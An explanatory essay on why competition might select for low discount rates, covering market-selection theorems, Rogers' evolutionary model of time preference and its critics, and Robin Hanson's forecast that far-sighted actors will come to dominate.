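# Selection for patience: why competition may favour low discount rates

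## Discount rates and how selection could lower them

Selection for patience is the hypothesis that competing organisms, organisations or minds that give more weight to the future tend to leave more successors or more wealth, and so gradually come to dominate. The idea has roots in evolutionary biology and economics. The anthropologist Alan Rogers argued in 1994 that natural selection should have left humans discounting the future at about 2 percent a year. Since the 1990s, economists have proved a series of theorems showing which investors end up holding a market's wealth. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Long Views Are Coming*, uses such reasoning to forecast that the world's dominant actors will one day care about the distant future and plan for it.

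### What a discount rate measures

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which an agent marks down a benefit because it comes later. Someone with a rate of 5 percent treats $105 next year as worth $100 now. The markdown compounds, so the same person values $100 due in fifty years at about $9 today, and $100 due in a century at less than $1. At a rate of 1 percent, $100 due in a century is worth about $37 today.

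The usual formula gives a benefit k years away a weight of 1/(1 + ρ)^k, where ρ is the discount rate. Economists often use the discount factor, β = 1/(1 + ρ), which is the weight on next year relative to this one, so a high factor means a low rate. Paul Samuelson proposed the formula in 1937, but he thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002, *Time Discounting and Time Preference*). An agent's time preference is its willingness to give up later benefits for earlier ones, and a patient agent has a low rate of time preference.

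An agent may prefer an earlier benefit for three reasons. One is that the later benefit may never arrive. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that the recipient dies or the payer defaults, an agent with no bias against the future will still discount later benefits by about 2 percent a year. The Scottish economist John Rae used this risk in 1834 to explain why "sailors and soldiers are prodigals" while people in safe trades and healthy countries live frugally.

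Another reason to discount future money is that people may expect to be richer later. An extra $100 does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so someone whose income is rising has a reason to want the money now, even if they care equally about every year of their life.

Lastly, an agent may simply care less about later times. Arthur Pigou attributed this to a defect in our "telescopic faculty" that makes future pleasures look smaller than they are. Frederick and colleagues use "time preference" for this attitude alone and "time discounting" for all the reasons together. Many economists call this attitude "pure time preference" to avoid confusion.

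Only some reasons for discounting the future put an investor at a competitive disadvantage. An investor who refuses a sound bond out of pure time preference falls behind rivals who buy it, so selection can favour more patient investors. Refusing a bond that will probably default brings no such disadvantage.

### Interest and growth

How much ground depends on the real interest rate, the yearly return on savings after inflation. Macroeconomists commonly write it as

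r = ρ + σg

where g is the growth rate of the economy and σ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. *AGI and the EMH* places some form of this equation at the centre of every model of dynamic macroeconomics. People who discount at 1 percent a year, have a σ of 1 and expect 2 percent growth will want a return of 3 percent before they save any more.

A fund that spends nothing grows at the interest rate r while the economy grows at g, so its share of the economy grows at r − g. With interest at 5 percent and growth at 3, the share doubles about every 35 years. With interest at 1 percent and growth at 3, the share halves in the same time, so patience alone cannot increase a fund's share when the economy grows faster than savings.

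When σ is 1, the equation reduces to r − g = ρ, so the gap between interest and growth equals the rate at which the typical saver discounts the future. A patient minority benefits from this gap, which comes from everyone else's impatience, but the gap should narrow as the minority's share of wealth rises.

Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart worked out where such a process might stop. Collins (2013) explains in *Natural selection and saving* that they concluded selection favours the "golden rule" rate of saving, which gives the highest level of consumption that successive generations can all enjoy. The corresponding discount rate equals long-run population growth, which they estimated at between zero and a few percent a year from European population figures since 1500. But people in rich Western countries save well below the golden rule rate, so either selection has not reached that point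 or something else, such as risks that affect everyone at once, keeps saving low.

### Two funds

Suppose two investment funds start with equal wealth and both earn 5 percent a year after inflation. The thrifty fund spends 1 percent of its wealth each year and the lavish fund spends 4 percent, so the thrifty fund grows at 4 percent a year and the lavish fund at 1 percent. With continuous compounding, the thrifty fund has e^(0.03t) times as much wealth as the lavish fund after t years.

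| Years | Thrifty fund (start = 1) | Lavish fund (start = 1) | Thrifty fund's share of joint wealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 68% |
| 50 | 7.4 | 1.6 | 82% |
| 100 | 54.6 | 2.7 | 95% |

After a century, the thrifty fund is e^3 (about 20) times as large as the other. Even if it begins with only 1 percent of the joint wealth, it reaches half after about 153 years. Its managers need no special skill at picking investments, since both funds earn the same return.

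In *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, Robson and Robalino (2025) similarly argue that the type whose pattern of births and deaths yields the fastest growth ends up dominating the population, whatever the initial mix of types.

Suppose that each year there is a 3 percent chance that thieves or bad managers wipe out the thrifty fund, while the lavish fund faces no such danger. The thrifty fund's chance of lasting a century is then e^(−3), about 5 percent. If it lasts, it is 20 times larger than the lavish fund, but 5 percent of 20 is 1, so the two funds have the same expected wealth. In about 95 cases out of 100, the lavish fund ends up owning everything. With a hundred funds of each kind and independent thefts, about five thrifty funds would remain, together holding roughly as much as the hundred lavish ones.

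Partial losses can be worse than this average suggests. If the thrifty fund has a 6 percent chance each year of losing half its wealth, its expected loss is again 3 percent a year and its expected wealth again matches the lavish fund's, but only because a few lucky funds raise the average. Each halving takes ln 2, or 0.69, off the logarithm of wealth, so the fund's typical growth rate is 4 percent minus 0.06 × 69 percent, or slightly less than zero. After a century, the typical thrifty fund is a little poorer than when it began, while the lavish fund has nearly tripled its wealth.

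In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), the economists Blume and Easley stress this difference between doing well on average and lasting. They cite Leo Breiman's 1961 result that the investors with the best chance of long-run survival maximise the expected logarithm of their returns rather than the expected return. They also report Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner's proof that firms which maximise the expected discounted sum of their dividends will almost surely fail in finite time, whereas some other policies give a firm a chance of lasting indefinitely.

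### Which investors survive

The two funds earn a fixed return, but in a real market the savers' own purchases raise asset prices and lower returns, and investors differ in judgement as well as in patience. Blume and Easley (2006) allow for both in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*. Markets are complete when investors can buy a claim on every possible event at every date. Blume and Easley prove that in such markets, investors' long-run survival depends only on discount factors and beliefs, not on their appetite for risk.

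Their later survey gives a simple version. A fixed number of investors live for ever, total consumption stays within fixed limits, and each period one of several events occurs, with the same true probabilities every time. Investor i has a discount factor β_i and believes that event s has probability q_is, when the true probability is p_s. The investor's survival index is

s_i = log β_i − Σ p_s log(p_s / q_is)

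The first term rises with patience. The sum, known as relative entropy, measures how far the investor's beliefs are from the truth, and is zero only when they are exactly right. Any investor whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning their consumption shrinks towards zero with probability one.

The proof compares two investors' marginal utilities, the value each would get from one more unit of consumption. Each investor buys more consumption for the dates they weight heavily and the events they think likely. The ratio of their marginal utilities therefore changes each period by a constant factor, which reflects their difference in patience, and a random factor, which reflects how likely each thought the event that happened. Over many periods the random factors average out to the difference in the accuracy of their beliefs, so the logarithm of the ratio drifts at a steady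 rate equal to the gap between the two indices. Suppose the drift raises one investor's marginal utility relative to the other's. Total consumption is bounded, so the other's marginal utility cannot fall towards zero. The first investor's marginal utility must then rise without limit, which requires their consumption to fall towards zero.

The two funds fit this scheme. An investor with logarithmic utility spends the fraction 1 − β of their wealth each period, so the thrifty fund behaves like an investor who discounts at about 1 percent a year and the lavish fund like one who discounts at about 4 percent. If their beliefs are equally good, their indices differ by about 3 percentage points, the same as the gap in growth rates found earlier. A 1992 theorem by Blume and Easley deals with savings rules directly, whether or not the investor has a rational reason to follow them. Under this theorem,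 an investor who saves at the highest rate in the market, and divides those savings among possible events in proportion to their true probabilities, eventually controls all the wealth.

Extra patience can offset a moderate error in beliefs, and the size of that error can be calculated. Suppose people bet once a year on a fair coin. Anna knows the coin is fair and discounts at 3 percent a year, so her index is about −3.0 percent. Ben thinks heads has a 60 percent chance and discounts at 0.5 percent. His mistake lowers his index by a further 2.0 points, to −2.5 percent. Ben's index is still higher than Anna's, so he eventually holds all the wealth, and the market price of a bet on heads settles at 60 percent instead of the correct 50 percent. If Ben thought the chance of heads was 65 percent, his mistake would lower his index by 4.7 points and Anna would win.

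Whether selection favours patience depends heavily on the assumptions about the market. Blume and Easley construct an incomplete market in which two traders share a discount factor but disagree about an asset. One correctly expects it to double their money, and the other wrongly expects it to triple. The accurate trader has no security with which to bet against the optimist. The optimist saves more because of the mistake, and within ten periods the accurate trader's share of their joint wealth falls from a half to under 2 percent. The survey also describes an example by Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay in which an incomplete market drives out a trader who is both accurate and patient.

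Rapid growth changes the result even in complete markets, because the expectation of being richer later also affects saving. Blume and Easley's formula for a growing economy can be rearranged to show that the survivor is the investor with the lowest total of ρ + σg plus a penalty for mistaken beliefs. The sum ρ + σg is the right-hand side of the interest-rate equation, so among equally accurate investors the winner is the one who would keep saving at the lowest interest rate. This investor may not have the lowest pure time preference. For example, an investor with ρ of 1 percent and σ of 3 beats one with ρ of 2 percent and σ of 1 in a stagnant economy, but loses once growth exceeds half a percent a year.

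If wealth has been flowing to patient people, market interest rates should imply more patience than the average person shows, because the rich have more influence on prices. The data roughly fit this prediction. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) cites a mean discount rate of about 33 percent a year for individual adults, against around 5 percent in macroeconomic models. This is weak evidence, though, because the individual estimates vary enormously with context, and Robson and Robalino suspect that rates measured in experiments partly reflect the mental difficulty of the task.

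### The argument in four premises

The general argument for selection for patience extends this reasoning beyond investors to any unit of selection. A unit of selection is anything that makes copies or successors of itself and competes with others, such as a gene, an organism, a firm, a culture or a copied mind. The argument has four premises.

1. Competing units differ in patience and pass their patience on. A thrifty fund stays thrifty when new managers take over, and a far-sighted culture raises far-sighted members.
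2. Patient units leave more successors or more wealth than impatient ones, because they put more of what they have into later growth.
3. Risk, theft and bad planning do not cancel that gain. Hanson builds part of this into the notion of a long view, which requires both caring about the distant future and being able to plan for it effectively.
4. Competition continues long enough for the difference to compound.

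If all four hold, patient units come to dominate.

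## Rogers' model: why animals that reproduce sexually discount the future

People discount the future, often by several percent a year or more. The argument so far suggests that selection should have made them patient, since animals have been competing for far longer than investment funds. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, Rogers traced part of this impatience to sexual reproduction. A child inherits only half of each parent's genes, so if a rare gene leads parents to save for their children, only about half the benefit goes to children who carry it.

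### Preferences, fitness and interest

Rogers assumed that human time preferences are in evolutionary equilibrium, a state in which no mutation that changes them could spread. Suppose a woman will give up one unit of food today for 1.5 units in ten years, but needs 2 units to end up with as many descendants as before. She will accept some trades that leave her with fewer descendants, so a mutation that made her more demanding would spread. If she insisted on 3 units, she would refuse some trades that would give her more descendants, so a mutation that made her less demanding would spread. In equilibrium, the rate at which she will trade present for future consumption equals the rate that leaves her Darwinian fitness (the long-run growth rate of her line of descent) unchanged.

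In a market, both rates must also equal the interest rate. A woman who can earn more interest than she requires will save more, consuming less now and more later, until saving more is no longer worth it to her. Rogers could therefore work out an interest rate from biology alone. His argument does not require ancient credit markets, because preferences could have reached equilibrium long before people began to lend at interest.

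Culture might also shape patience. Rogers argued that selection shaped the capacity for culture too, so people tend to learn what selection would have favoured anyway. He conceded that a purely genetic model predicts less well where cultural transmission is important.

### A mother who saves for her daughter

To find the rate that leaves fitness unchanged, Rogers used the theory of kin selection, which W. D. Hamilton published in 1964 to explain altruism towards relatives. The calculation depends on relatedness and reproductive value.

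Relatedness, r, is the chance that an individual's relative also carries a rare gene the individual has. It is 1 for the individual itself or an exact copy, 1/2 for a child and 1/4 for a grandchild.

Reproductive value, v, is the expected future contribution of an individual of a given age to the gene pool, discounted at the population growth rate. Future births are discounted because a birth adds a smaller share to a larger population. If the population doubles before a child is born, the child's share of it is half as large.

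Rogers writes i for the real interest rate and ρ for population growth, so r and ρ do not mean here what they meant in the macroeconomists' interest-rate equation.

Suppose a gene leads a mother to give up a small part c of her own chance of survival, so that a relative's chance of survival will rise by b after τ years. The gene neither spreads nor declines if

c × v(mother) = b × r × e^(−ρτ) × v(relative)

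The left side is the mother's loss in future births, and the right side is the relative's gain, reduced to account for population growth and the chance that the relative lacks the gene.

Now let the relative be a daughter who, one generation from now, will be exactly as old as her mother is today. Their reproductive values at that age are the same, so they cancel. Relatedness is 1/2 and the delay is one generation, T, which leaves

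b/c = 2e^(ρT)

In a population of constant size, the daughter must therefore gain twice what her mother gives up. Rogers also assumed that mother and daughter are equally well off at that age, so that an extra unit of consumption does as much for one as for the other. The same ratio then applies to consumption. Savings grow by a factor of e^(iT) over a generation, so in equilibrium

2e^(ρT) = e^(iT), and therefore i = (ln 2)/T + ρ

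Mothers in Taiwan in 1906 were on average 28.9 years old at childbirth, which is typical of human populations. With no population growth, the formula gives an interest rate of 0.693/28.9, or about 2.4 percent a year. Rogers considered this reasonably close to observed long-term rates. He expected the interest rate to change little when population growth speeds up or slows down, because genes respond to average growth over a long evolutionary history, and that average was close to zero.

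The discount compounds with each generation. A benefit to a grandchild counts for a quarter as much as the same benefit to oneself at the same age, and a benefit to a descendant ten generations away, after roughly 290 years, counts for about a thousandth as much.

If the mother receives the benefit herself, r is 1 and the halving does not apply. She still discounts her own later years because her reproductive value falls as she ages.

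### How the rate changes with age

People seldom know decades ahead which member of the family will receive a benefit. Rogers therefore built another version of the model, in which each benefit goes, when it arrives, to the donor or one of her descendants, depending on where it would do most to pass on the donor's genes. For his main results, he used birth records from 19th-century Mormons in Utah and a life table with a life expectancy of about 45 years.

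The table gives his discount rates for a 20-year-old woman and the value she would place on a survival benefit due at the end of each period.

| Her age during the period | Discount rate per year | Value at 20 of a benefit due at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20–25 | 5.9% | 0.74 |
| 25–30 | 5.0% | 0.58 |
| 30–35 | 1.2% | 0.55 |
| 35–40 | 0.7% | 0.53 |

She values a benefit due at 40 at just over half its nominal value, and nearly all of that discount comes from the first ten years, when her own reproductive value falls quickly. By her late thirties, she may have a daughter close to adulthood who could use the benefit instead. The daughter's rising reproductive value, even when halved, makes up for most of the mother's decline.

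For delays of five to ten years, the model predicts that young adults discount fastest, older adults more slowly and preteen children slowest of all. For delays of more than 50 years, it predicts that people of every age discount at roughly 2 percent a year, because the benefit will almost certainly go to their descendants.

Mortality has little effect on the discount rate. Rogers compared populations with life expectancies of 20 and 80 years and found nearly the same rate in both. A population with many deaths must also have many births to keep its size, and this higher fertility raises the value of surviving to a later age by about as much as the extra deaths lower it.

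Rogers' model does not predict that people will change their minds as a reward gets closer, as when someone plans on Monday to diet on Tuesday and then eats cake. Economists often attribute such reversals to discount rates that fall with the length of the delay. Rogers' rates fall too, but they depend almost entirely on how old the person will be when the benefit arrives, so two future benefits keep the same relative value as they approach.

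As evidence for the age pattern, Rogers cited high crime rates among young adults, and studies that found rapid discounting in college students but not in people close to retirement. This evidence is weak because crime has many other causes and the studies of the two age groups used different methods.

### When offspring are exact copies

If offspring are genetically identical to their parent, r is 1. The daughter then needs to gain only e^(ρT) times what her mother gives up, so the ln 2 term disappears and i = ρ. With no population growth, selection favours a discount rate of zero between generations.

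Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, had in effect already studied this case. Rogers borrowed their method of comparing preferences with fitness, but pointed out that parents and offspring in their model are genetically identical, which he called unrealistic for humans. Each individual in the model lives for a single period and invests in the next generation, so their golden rule of saving matches Rogers' formula without the ln 2 term.

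Hansson and Stuart also describe the selected individuals as maximising an undiscounted sum of the average person's well-being in each generation. This is consistent with a discount rate equal to population growth. If the population doubles every generation, each person in the next generation gets half the weight, but that generation has twice as many people, so every generation as a whole counts equally.

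Rogers' paper explains why selection makes animals that reproduce sexually impatient, and the case for patience comes from removing the term for sexual reproduction from his model. In a population of constant size, a parent with identical offspring would value a benefit ten generations away as much as the same benefit today, while a sexual parent would value it about a thousandth as much. Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, used the same contrast to predict that the longer horizon of asexual reproduction would win out.

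### Objections to the 2 percent figure

In a 2008 comment on Rogers' paper, also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, Robson and Szentes argued that his interest rate does not follow from his premises. One of their objections is to his definition of reproductive value, taken from the biologist R. A. Fisher, which counts all births alike. If parents can save for their children, some children start life with more than others and are likely to leave more descendants.

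They illustrated this with an imaginary animal that lives for at most three years. It breeds at ages one, two and three, but has spare food to give its newborn young only at two. Its offspring are therefore better provided for if they are born when it is two than when it is three. Fisher's definition doesn't account for this difference, so it undervalues helping a newborn survive to two and overvalues the parent's own survival to three. In this example, at least, selection favours saving more for offspring than Rogers' formula predicts.

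Their other main objection is that the delay depends on the mother's age. A mother can save for a newborn daughter to use when the daughter reaches the mother's current age, which takes 20 years if the mother is 20 and 30 years if she is 30. Savings must double over the delay in both cases, which requires an interest rate of 3.5 percent for the younger mother but only 2.3 percent for the older one, so no single market rate can satisfy both. At 2.4 percent, savings grow by a factor of only 1.6 in 20 years, so the younger mother would save nothing in this way, while the older mother would want to save more than she does.

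Rogers had acknowledged that his equation holds only if the mother makes some transfer of this kind. In Robson and Szentes' example she makes none, and other kinds of saving set the interest rate. Rogers' second version, in which the recipients are uncertain, does not assume a single fixed delay, but it still relies on Fisher's definition of reproductive value.

Robson and Szentes nevertheless strongly supported Rogers' general approach. They agreed that a relatedness of one half is important in how parents trade present for future consumption. But they found that survival chances at each age matter too, so relatedness no longer determines a particular interest rate.

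A later model casts doubt on whether sex makes animals impatient. In *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012) considered adults who cannot store food and who divide it each year between their own survival and that of their newborn young. Sex halves the value a parent places on each newborn, whether born this year or next, so the factor of one half cancels when the parent compares food this year with food next year.

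Sex affects discounting indirectly in this model. Sexual parents keep more food for themselves, so they are more likely to survive to the next year and have less reason to discount it. If a newborn's chance of survival rises in direct proportion to the food it receives, sex makes adults strictly more patient.

This result concerns how an adult trades food at one age for food at another, while Rogers' formula concerns what a parent will give up for a child a generation later. Robson and colleagues also found that sexual parents always give their newborns less than asexual parents would, which is consistent with Rogers' model. Exact copying should therefore make parents provide more for their successors, but it need not make them more patient about their own lives.

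### Deaths and shared catastrophes

Rogers' interest-rate formula also leaves out the chance that the daughter dies before the benefit arrives. In *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (2008 working paper, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2009), Robson and Samuelson first considered a population in which each individual's risk of death is independent of everyone else's. They showed that selection favours a discount rate equal to population growth plus mortality, because an individual who delays having a child may die first, and everyone else's descendants multiply in the meantime. If the population grows at 1 percent a year and 2 percent of adults die each year, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it raises the expected number of births by about 3 percent.

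For most of human history this sum would have been small. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates of annual mortality among modern hunter-gatherers of about 1 percent for ten-year-olds and 4 percent for sixty-year-olds, and of population growth close to zero over two million years. But droughts, epidemics and hard winters kill many people at once, and they showed that such shared risks raise the discount rate that selection favours.

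Shared disasters reduce long-run growth more than scattered deaths do, for the same reason that occasional halvings reduce a fund's typical growth. If the human population barely grew over two million years and disasters were common, it must have grown quickly between disasters. In *Impatience and aggregate risk*, Collins (2013) compares this history to the teeth of a saw, with long rises and sudden drops.

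A disaster that kills the same fraction of patient and impatient people leaves their relative numbers unchanged, so selection between them depends on how fast each type multiplies in the years when the population grows. If someone delays having children in those years, their descendants quickly become a smaller share of the population.

Robson and Robalino illustrate this with a population in which women have children from age 15 to 45, with a 15 percent chance of a daughter each year. That rate is based on the Ache, who were hunter-gatherers in Paraguay. If nobody died before 45, the population would grow at 5.5 percent a year. Ordinary deaths of 2 percent a year reduce this to 3.5 percent. A 1 percent chance each year of a catastrophe that kills 97 percent of people would cancel the remaining growth over the long run.

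Selection would favour a discount rate of 5.5 percent, compared with the roughly 3 percent predicted by adding long-run growth of zero, ordinary deaths of 2 percent and a roughly 1 percent yearly chance of dying in a catastrophe. The assumed catastrophe is severe, but Robson and Robalino point to genetic evidence that the number of human ancestors fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago.

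Individuals in this model reproduce asexually, so this source of impatience remains even when offspring are exact copies of their parent. Ordinary mortality should matter less to a parent if an identical offspring inherits all its savings, because the parent's death does not cancel the investment. Rapid growth among competitors would still be a reason not to wait.

### Predicted and measured rates

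Measured discount rates are often much higher than any of these predictions. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates of 12 to 20 percent a year, compared with Rogers' 2 percent and the 1 to 4 percent that ordinary mortality would explain. Shared catastrophes explain part of the difference. Robson and Robalino argue that a rate of about 5 percent accounts for most estimates from outside the laboratory. They doubt that the higher rates found in experiments are accurate, but if those rates are accurate, shared catastrophes do not fully explain them.

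Some of the remaining gap may come from changes in income over a lifetime. Hunter-gatherers become more productive until about age 45, so food is scarcer for a young parent than it will be later. An extra meal now therefore helps a newborn more than the same meal would in a few years. Robson and colleagues expect adults under about 45 to discount faster than mortality and population growth alone would imply, and older adults to discount more slowly. They cite studies that found this pattern.

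Rogers' model and a later one give different predictions for children and old people. Chu, Chien and Lee (2008), in *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, measured benefits in energy instead of chances of survival. A young child who gets extra food grows sooner and can then gather more food with a larger body, so the benefit of early energy compounds. Their model predicts high discount rates in infancy, a fall until about the age of maturity and a rise later in life as mortality and the demands of reproduction increase. Rogers predicted nearly the reverse, with preteen children the most patient and young adults the least.

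Differences in patience between countries may offer a further test. A survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries found large differences, with Sweden among the more patient countries and Egypt among the less patient. Robson and Robalino suggest checking whether the ancestors of less patient populations had higher birth and death rates. Their model implies that if populations grew little over the long run, higher mortality would have selected for faster discounting, whereas Rogers found that mortality should have almost no effect.

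## Hanson's argument that long views will win

Cultures and firms do not reproduce sexually, so Rogers' halving per generation should not apply to them. They have also competed for a long time, so some of them should by now be very patient. In a 2018 blog post, *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson asks why they do not seem to be.

### Why future influence looks cheap

Hanson describes the present world as the result of a long contest to control the future. Biological evolution favoured organisms that made later organisms resemble them, and cultural evolution favoured nations, religions, cities, firms and families that did the same with their successors. Financial returns have long stayed well above growth rates, so an organisation that reinvested everything could buy a growing share of the world. If returns exceeded growth by two percentage points, a city that owned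 one ten-thousandth of the world's wealth would own about a tenth of it after 345 years. Individuals die and cannot control the heirs who spend their money, but Hanson thinks this should be much less of a problem for larger cultural units, so he asks why they do not save more.

The size of the puzzle depends on which return one uses. *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate* (Stefanski and Trew, 2023) puts today's global real interest rate at 2 to 3 percent, close to the growth rate of the world economy. A fund that earned only this rate would grow little faster than the economy. Shares have returned more, but part of that extra return compensates investors for risk.

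Hanson gives other evidence that people handle distant goals badly. Projects costing over a billion dollars take up 8 percent of world production, and they usually run late, exceed their budgets and lose money overall. Families that grow rich often fail to pass on the habits that made them so. The clearest exceptions he finds are religions and ideologies, which work hard to teach the young and win converts.

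He considers three explanations:

- **Genes still rule.** Culture serves genetic ends, and genes still set discount rates. Rogers' formula implies that interest should exceed growth by about 2.4 points, which is roughly the size of gap Hanson has in mind.
- **People plan badly.** Cultures learned long ago not to trust people with long-term plans or large stores of wealth. They invested in converts, children and war because managers find these harder to steal or waste.
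- **Cultures learn slowly.** They have found ways to pursue distant goals in a few areas, such as religion, but have no general method yet. Elsewhere, the shorter horizon of genes still prevails.

Hanson leans towards the view that cultures learn slowly. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) show in *Why wait?* that slower growth in a reward has the same observable effect as faster discounting, so data on saving cannot show which explanation is right. An organisation that expects its managers to steal 3 percent of its wealth a year will save as little as an honest one that discounts 3 points faster. But the explanations imply different futures, because better protection against theft could make an organisation patient quite soon, whereas genetic control of discounting might last as long as humans are in charge.

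### Long View Day

If cultures are still learning, their neglect of the future should be temporary. In *Long Views Are Coming*, also from 2018, Hanson argues that planning horizons have already grown. Predators plan over part of a chase, and human foragers did not plan much further ahead. Farmers learned to save grain for the winter and seed for the spring. Modern organisations can carry out modest plans that span a few years but often fail at longer ones.

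Hanson added that machine learning systems tended to react to current stimuli even when selected for results at the end of a game. By May 2026, the best AI agents succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert roughly 16 hours, the limit of reliable measurement in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Hanson expects competition to keep favouring units that care about the distant future and can plan for it, until they dominate. He calls the date when this happens "Long View Day" and ranks it among the most important dates ahead, because today's leaders tolerate avoidable risks to humanity's whole future. Even after that day, he thinks far-sighted powers may fight over where the future should go, or fail to coordinate.

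Hanson calls progress towards this day a "race to the top", because each nation, firm or family gains by learning to plan further ahead. None of them needs to wait for a treaty, and someone who helps their own group do this also helps the world.

Hanson's argument is more convincing for saving than for protecting everyone from shared dangers. A nation that saves more keeps the wealth, but one that pays to deflect an asteroid also protects its rivals and ends up slightly poorer than they are. Competition therefore rewards such protection less reliably, at least until one group owns so much of the future that it would pay for the protection alone.

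### How to hasten it

Hanson wants a more reliable way of making long-term plans, rather than simply adopting the ones advocates now recommend, which he thinks are usually poor. He suspects that the main problem is accountability, since a failed five-year plan can wreck a career but someone who writes a fifty-year plan can retire comfortably before it fails.

One of Hanson's remedies is the prediction market, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He admits that long-term markets may have special problems. One is that a bet ties up money. Suppose a ticket costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if some event happens within fifty years. A trader who correctly puts the chance at 60 percent expects to gain 20 percent, but over fifty years that is less than 0.4 percent a year. Unless the market pays interest on stakes, the trader has little reason to correct the price.

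Even with good plans, the people in charge might prefer quick results. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines a society of ems, software emulations of particular human brains that can run at different speeds. He suggests giving slow ems control of long-term decisions. An em that runs at a tenth of human speed experiences a decade as one year. If it discounts by 5 percent for each year it experiences, it discounts by only about 0.5 percent per calendar year.

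Without ems, he would look for cultural settings in which ordinary people take longer views. If that failed, he would free some organisations from close human control and let competition select the far-sighted ones. His example is an investment fund that is allowed to reinvest all its assets. Hanson admits that creating powerful entities whose preferences differ from those of living humans "gives me pause". But he replies that if ordinary humans discount the future, refusing to create such entities seems to mean neglecting the future for ever, and he fears that this neglect would do too much harm.

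### Longer horizons leave less choice

In a later post, *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson argues that planning further ahead leaves people less free to pursue whatever they want. Someone can make art and ignore work, food and friends if they care only about the next 24 hours, but not if they care about the next decade. A nation concerned only with a two-year pandemic can borrow heavily and let schooling slip, but one that hopes to prosper for a century must watch its debts, birth rate and institutions, and compare them with those of its rivals.

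Small disadvantages matter more over longer periods. If a country grows one percentage point a year more slowly than a rival of the same initial size, it will be about 1 percent smaller after a year. It will be a little over a third of the rival's size after a century, and less than 1 percent after five centuries.

Hanson concludes that people who care about the distant future should study competition and ally with groups that could win it. He complains that most of them assume competition can be overruled. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), he attacks a proposal based on that assumption, that humanity should spend centuries or more working out what is valuable before starting ambitious projects such as settling space.

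A reader of *Long Views Are Competitive* drew the opposite lesson, arguing that if competition is fierce, the world will settle into much the same state whatever anyone does now, so people should concentrate on futures in which competition is weak. This is a good reply if competition allows only one outcome, but if several quite different groups could win, it still matters which of them people help.

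### Does patience pass to successors?

Selection can make firms or cultures patient only if their successors inherit the trait. There is some evidence of inheritance in families. Stefanski and Trew cite studies in Denmark and Bangladesh that found parents pass their preferences on to their children through genes, imitation or upbringing.

The evidence is weaker over longer periods. *Persistence* (2023) reviews seven studies of how historical events and values affect people generations later, on subjects such as trust, gender roles and antisemitism, and finds moderate evidence that the effects last. A rough average of the correlations suggests that a difference of one standard deviation in the past predicts a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations today. The studies that tried to isolate cause and effect suggest about 0.11. Studies of immigrants' children indicate that parents pass something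 on, but cannot separate upbringing from genes.

Hanson's posts offer no direct evidence about firms, and a new manager can easily abandon an old policy. But selection can favour thrift even when inheritance is imperfect. The thrifty fund in the earlier example gained 3 percentage points a year on the lavish one. If managers change every 20 years, thrifty funds gain about 82 percent on lavish ones between changes. If each new team had a one-in-five chance of abandoning thrift, thrifty funds would still gain ground, but more slowly. They would stop gaining if that chance exceeded about 45 percent. Copied minds should preserve thrift better than firms, since each copy starts with the habits of the original.

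Hanson has become less confident that cultures will keep adapting. More recently, he warned on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, that civilisations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless they find ways to adapt other than mass death and fragmentation.

### Caring about the future and planning for it

Selection can produce concern for the distant future without producing skill in planning for it. In Blume and Easley's market models, for example, a patient investor with poor judgement may outlast a less patient one with better judgement.

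Outside such markets, poor planning can make patience a handicap. An organisation that cares about the distant future may spend heavily on fifty-year projects, and if most of these fail, it will fall behind rivals that never tried. Selection would then work against concern for the future until planning improved. Long-term planning also improves slowly because the results take long to arrive. In a century, an organisation can learn from a hundred one-year plans but only two consecutive fifty-year plans.

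Saving is an exception, since a fund can reinvest its returns without much forecasting. The main danger to the fund is theft or mismanagement, which can cancel all its gains. Patient organisations may therefore need trustworthy managers before good forecasters.

### Ageing and the missing contest

A reader of *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* objected that ageing explains most discounting and relatedness explains very little. The reader argued that parents spend on their children instead of their future selves because those future selves will be old. Ageing affects sexual and asexual creatures alike, so exact copying would not make much difference to discounting.

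Rogers' formula shows where this objection is right. The table gives the discount rate over one generation in a population of constant size, ignoring accidental deaths.

| | Each child shares half the parent's genes | Each child is an exact copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent ages | About 2.4% a year | 0% |
| Parent does not age | 0% | 0% |

The 2.4 percent rate depends on ageing, because a parent that never aged could save for its own future without the discount of one half that comes with saving for a child. It also depends on sexual reproduction, because an ageing parent with identical offspring could save for them at no discount. Copying therefore makes a substantial difference over generations.

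The objection is stronger within a single lifetime, because the high discount rates Rogers found for young women came mostly from ageing. But Tannira and Bettencourt report that mortality alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times lower than those observed in humans and animals. All this barely weakens Hanson's forecast, because firms, cultures and copied minds need not age as bodies do.

Another reader, responding to *Long Views Are Coming*, denied that there has ever been a real contest over the distant future. Evolution has no goals, and it selects organisms for how well they reproduce in their present surroundings. Those surroundings contain little information about the distant future, so selection cannot shape minds to plan for it.

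This objection weakens Hanson's puzzle. If nobody has yet competed seriously over the next thousand years, it is not surprising that influencing them takes few resources. The objection weakens his prediction less, since a fund that spends little overtakes one that spends a lot whether or not anyone intends to control the future. It is most persuasive about planning, where selection has so few results to act on.

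### Has selection already made people more patient?

If selection favours patience, we might find historical evidence of it. Galor and Özak (2016) argue in *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference* that farming made people more patient where crops gave a better reward for waiting.

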